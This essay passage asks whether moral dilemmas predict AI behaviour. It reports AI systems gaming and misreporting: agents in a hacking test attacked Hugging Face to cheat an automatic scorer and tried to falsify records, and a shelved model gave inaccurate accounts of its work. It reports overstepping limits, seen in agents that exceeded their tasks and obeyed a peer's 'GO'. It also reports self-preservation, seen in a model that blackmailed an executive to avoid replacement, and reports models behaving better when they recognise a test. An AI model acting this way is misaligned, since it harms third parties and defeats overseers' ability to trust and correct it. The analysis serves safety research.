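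One prompt described Dana's situation and asked the model which option she should choose. A separate prompt told the model it *was* Dana and asked it to choose. OLMo-3, a small open model from the research institute Ai2, consistently judged that Dana should enter the honest figure. But when told it was Dana, it entered 29 minutes instead in 20 of 32 attempts. Across the scenarios that qualified for the comparison, it did what it judged to be wrong about one time in five.

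The comparison is not quite even, because the model wrote out its reasons before judging but had to choose an action by giving a single letter. Reblitz-Richardson partly controlled for this with a second version of each scenario that removed the pressure, such as the bonus and the threat to Dana's job. OLMo-3 acted against its judgement less often in these versions, so the pressure itself had an effect. Letting the model think about the stakes before acting also brought its choices closer to its judgements.

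Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had this gap, but the experiment detected none in Ai2's Tulu 3. Meta and Ai2 started from the same pretrained model and trained it further in different ways. Whether a model acts on its judgement therefore seems to depend on that later training, and a test of its judgement alone could miss the difference.

Other studies have found larger gaps, though some are hard to interpret. Reblitz-Richardson cites Strakhov and Claude (2025), who found that nine models reversed 47.6% of 351 choices when they had to act with tools instead of saying what was right in theory. But the figure includes changes in both directions, and some of the reversals were probably due to chance, because each model answered only once in each mode, with some randomness in its answers.

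All of these models were still making choices in stories. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), concludes that the gap widens sharply once models work as autonomous agents. In simulated companies, models that scored well on tests of moral judgement sometimes acted destructively when their goals conflicted or they came under social pressure.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of their hacking skills. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, and break into a practice program in one specified way. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describe the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages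 and files. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of these agents ran on an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete the way the test required. They began looking for a way to trick the automatic scorer, and for information that Hugging Face might hold about how the scorer worked. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer.

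OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a similar account. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. The agents had already obtained answers by cheating, but they believed the scorer would check how they got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

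In August, Wijk and colleagues reported that agents often recognised that the attack was out of scope. They had read the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning that models write before they act. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This is evidence against what Fortune (2026) suggested in July, before these reports came out, that the models might not have considered their work cheating. If Fortune's suggestion were right, the agents would have lacked moral knowledge, and a dilemma might have exposed this.

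Some agents did hold back. One refused to take part because the activity was malicious. Another asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. A third vetoed this as a form of manipulation, though both were involved in the wider effort. But Wijk and colleagues conclude that ethical concerns "only rarely materially limited" what the agents did. In about 1,300 records, they found three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human what was going on, and none in which it tried.

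OpenAI describes an agent that paused before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised that this would do real harm. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board, with a six-minute deadline. Although the first agent had judged the harm correctly, it wrongly assumed that the other agent could authorise the action, and carried on.

These findings have limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to sort through the records, even though that model had taken part in the attack. They admit that it could have misled them. A chain of thought also may not show what caused an action. But the point about moral knowledge requires only that the agents could produce the correct judgement, and the quotations show that at least some of them did.

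### Would a dilemma have predicted it?

Neither report gives the internal model's score on any set of moral dilemmas, so we can't check directly. But a model that describes an attack as unethical while joining it would presumably say the same in a questionnaire, and so would have received a misleadingly good score.

A researcher who asked about a dilemma in an ordinary chat would also have been studying the model in a setting closer to ChatGPT, where it can behave more safely. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often the model compromised infrastructure during the same hacking test. The rate could be more than 100 times lower with the instructions and software that surround models in ChatGPT.

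The number of agents also matters. Suppose that only 1 in 10,000 agents would think of setting up a message board like this one (the figure is invented). If a company runs 20,000 agents independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. A tester who put the same situation to the model 1,000 times would have less than a 10% chance of seeing it happen. Once one agent had set up the board, the others would face a different situation from the one the tester had described. During the main phase of the attack, over 90% of the agents on the message board joined in.

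A better-designed dilemma might have revealed more. A tester could have told a model that its task was impossible, that other agents were breaking into an outside company's systems to cheat, and that they wanted its help. If the model had been required to act rather than comment, some versions might well have joined in. But this scenario is much easier to write now than it was in June.

The best warnings came from what the agents had already done, and detecting them did not require asking the model about trolley problems. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and getting out of their test environments. An OpenAI team had noticed message board activity in late May. OpenAI later found that complex forms of cheating had become more common during one of the training runs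 that led to the internal model, and that the training had reinforced them. It also says that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI made this decision because, in internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking first (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

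These are failures of conduct. A model could write that an employee should report her work honestly and stay within her authority, and then misreport its own work and exceed its own authority. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. The original report in the *Wall Street Journal* did not name the evaluations, so it is hard to judge how good they were. But the reasons OpenAI has given all concern how the model behaved while working.

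According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the model had also improved by becoming less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became hard. Customers want this persistence, but OpenAI had blamed the July incident partly on agents that rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. Persistence is useful or dangerous depending on whether the agent stays within its limits, and a choice between two tracks is too brief to show whether it will.

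OpenAI's response to the July incident includes training agents to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is broken. To find out whether this training works, testers need broken tasks, someone the agent can ask, and enough time for any effect of repeated failure to show in the agent's behavior.

### When a model recognises the test

Realistic tests have their own weakness, because a model may realise it is being tested and behave better than usual. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published a joint study in which they trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. The rate of covert actions for o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' chains of thought often mentioned that the situation might be a test of their alignment. Covert actions became rarer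 when the researchers made the models more aware of being tested, and more common when they made them less aware.

Some of the improvement may therefore have come from recognising tests. Anthropic had published a related result that June, from an experiment in which models working as email agents could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was a test. That comparison doesn't prove cause and effect, since the model might have been more inclined to call the situation real when it was already going to blackmail the executive. The later experiment is better evidence because the researchers directly changed the model's awareness of being tested.

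Test results can badly understate how often a model misbehaves if the model can recognise tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, it will misbehave in only 1% of all tests.

Trolley cases are among the easiest tests to recognise, because nobody who asks about five workmen, a runaway trolley and a switch actually has to decide what to do about them. A good answer is therefore even weaker evidence of a model's dispositions. *Is Friendly AI an Attractor?* reports the view of Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, that developers still don't know how to ensure that a model has aligned goals rather than aligned behaviour that hides other goals.

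Recognition also weakens the Turing test, but differently. In the San Diego experiments, the plain prompt told the models that they were taking a Turing test, so their behaviour can't be treated as unobserved. A win is still good evidence of ability, but a loss is weaker evidence of inability, because a model that recognised the test could lose deliberately. Neither result is much evidence of what a model would do when nobody had asked it to play a game, such as whether it would deceive a customer.

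The agents in July knew they were in a test, and this seems to have made them behave worse. They reasoned at length about what the automatic scorer would reward, which OpenAI calls metagaming, and some tried to falsify the records they thought it would read. They showed much less interest in how their actions would look to people. So recognising a test doesn't necessarily make a model behave better, because the model may try to do whatever it thinks the test rewards. In an ethics questionnaire, that is to give an ethical answer.

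### One letter or a tool call

Defenders of dilemmas can reply that a simple choice may still predict conduct. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) studies conflicts in which a model can protect a goal only by doing something harmful. It presents the same conflict in several forms, including a question with a one-letter answer, a short story with an open-ended reply, and a simulated mailbox that the model had to search with tools to learn what was happening.

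In one version, the model made a one-letter choice and then used a tool, and the choice predicted the tool call almost perfectly. Adding a fictional background made the model more likely to refuse, but largely preserved the ranking of conflicts by how likely they were to end in harm. A researcher with a limited budget could therefore use simple questions to find the most dangerous conflicts, then build realistic tests for those.

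This is the strongest evidence in favour of dilemmas, although it comes from a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, which was already old when the study appeared. The model also made the tool call straight after its choice, when consistency would have been easiest. The *rate* of harm changed a good deal between versions. It rose when the model had to reply with a tool call instead of ordinary text, and fell when the model had to discover the conflict itself.

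That fall is less reassuring than it sounds. Jaipersaud and Creager split the rate of harmful actions into two parts:

rate of harm = (share of runs that reach a decision) × (share of those decisions that are harmful).

In an invented example, an agent does the harmful thing in 6 runs out of 100, refuses in 4, and never reaches a decision in the other 90. Its rate of harm is 6%, but it chooses harm in 60% of the runs where it reaches a decision. A more capable agent that always reached a decision and decided in the same way would do harm ten times as often. In the simulated mailbox and similar settings, low rates of harm came mostly from runs that never reached a decision, and less from refusals.

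The simple questions also allowed Jaipersaud and Creager to study *how* the model weighed a goal against a harm. They had it compare goals with one another to get a score for importance, and compare harms to get a score for severity. Over half of the variation in its choices, in conflicts they had held back for testing, followed a rule of the form

log-odds of harm ≈ a + b × importance − c × severity,

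where the log-odds rise as harm becomes more likely, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the data.

If a model followed this rule exactly, nothing would be forbidden to it, because a sufficiently important goal would make it more likely than not to choose even the most severe harm. Foot's judge, by contrast, may not frame an innocent man even to prevent a greater number of deaths. The rule leaves much of the variation unexplained, so the model may have some firm limits that the rule doesn't capture. The trolley problem helps us see how to look for such limits. If raising the stakes eventually makes the model do harm, it is weighing that harm against the goal rather than treating it as forbidden.

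### Breaking a rule for a good end

The trolley problem's main question, whether you may harm somebody as a means to a good end, is close to one that agents already face. Thomson's test for whether a victim is used as a means is to imagine the victim gone. By that test, the agents used Hugging Face as a means in July, because they wanted information they thought it held and would have had to look elsewhere without it.

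Some agents also seemed to have generous motives. Wijk and colleagues found agents that risked failing their own tasks to get information for others and called this altruistic. Under Foot's distinction, the duty not to damage a stranger's property is stricter than any duty to help your peers, especially when you are helping them to cheat. An agent that acted on this distinction would have stopped, but, as before, several agents seem to have reached this conclusion and carried on.

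Reblitz-Richardson also wrote scenarios in which following a written rule hurts someone who isn't there. For example, an employee might need a manager's approval before warning customers about contaminated food, but be unable to reach the manager in time. In the main set of scenarios, thinking before acting had brought OLMo-3's choices closer to its own judgement of what was right. Here, it made OLMo-3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B more likely to obey the rule and less likely to protect the absent person. It also moved Llama 3.1 towards contacting the person who could give approval, though this effect was much smaller.

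Even so, there is a case for making agents follow rules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent breaks a rule 100 times because it is convinced that this will do good. It is right 90 times, preventing one injury each time, and wrong 10 times, causing 20 injuries each time. Although it is usually right, it prevents 90 injuries and causes 200. If its mistakes caused only five injuries each, breaking the rule would do more good than harm. Whether the agent should follow the rule therefore depends on how reliable its judgement is and how bad its mistakes are. Thomson fixes both in advance for her bystander. Dilemmas can make designers notice that they have to choose, but designers need evidence about the agent to choose well.

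Dilemmas may also reveal that a system is willing to trade human lives for its own survival. Landes tried to test for this by putting a model's server on the track. If a model had openly and consistently chosen its server over 20 people, its developers would have had a strong reason not to put it in charge of anything. But they would need to see consistent choices before concluding that it had such a preference. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) tested seven models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families on trade-offs specific to AI systems, and few of the 48 combinations of model and type of trade-off passed its tests for consistent preferences. Like checks on a car's software, such tests are also much better at finding danger than at ruling it out.

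### Whose values?

Even if researchers solve the problem that worries Soares and Yudkowsky, and can build a system that reliably pursues whatever aim they give it, somebody still has to choose the aim. The philosopher Iason Gabriel made this point in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), separating the technical problem of getting values into a system from the question of which values to put there. He also distinguished between doing what people say, what they intend, what they want and what is good for them, which often differ. He proposed looking for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept, rather than waiting for philosophers to discover the true morality.

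An obedient AI still raises moral questions, because its users will sometimes want to harm people. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill compared a perfectly obedient AI to a hammer, which will hit a nail or somebody's head, whichever its user chooses. At the other extreme is an AI with entirely its own goals, which helps people only when doing so serves those goals. MacAskill thinks the interesting debate is about where AI should fall between the two. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that this choice will matter more as systems improve, because it expects AI to become involved in almost all of the world's most important decisions, from advising political leaders to drafting laws.

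Moral dilemmas are a reasonable way to have that debate. People can use them to find out where they disagree and which principles they will accept, as the German commission did for cars. This doesn't require trusting a machine's answers, because the answers that matter come from people.

An obedient system also needs to know whom to obey. The agent that saw "GO" on the message board was following an instruction, and OpenAI is now training its models to distrust instructions from anyone without the authority to give them. Another agent trying to cheat on a test clearly lacks that authority, but it is harder to decide who has it when a user and the company that built the model want different things, or when a government wants something that both of them think is wrong.
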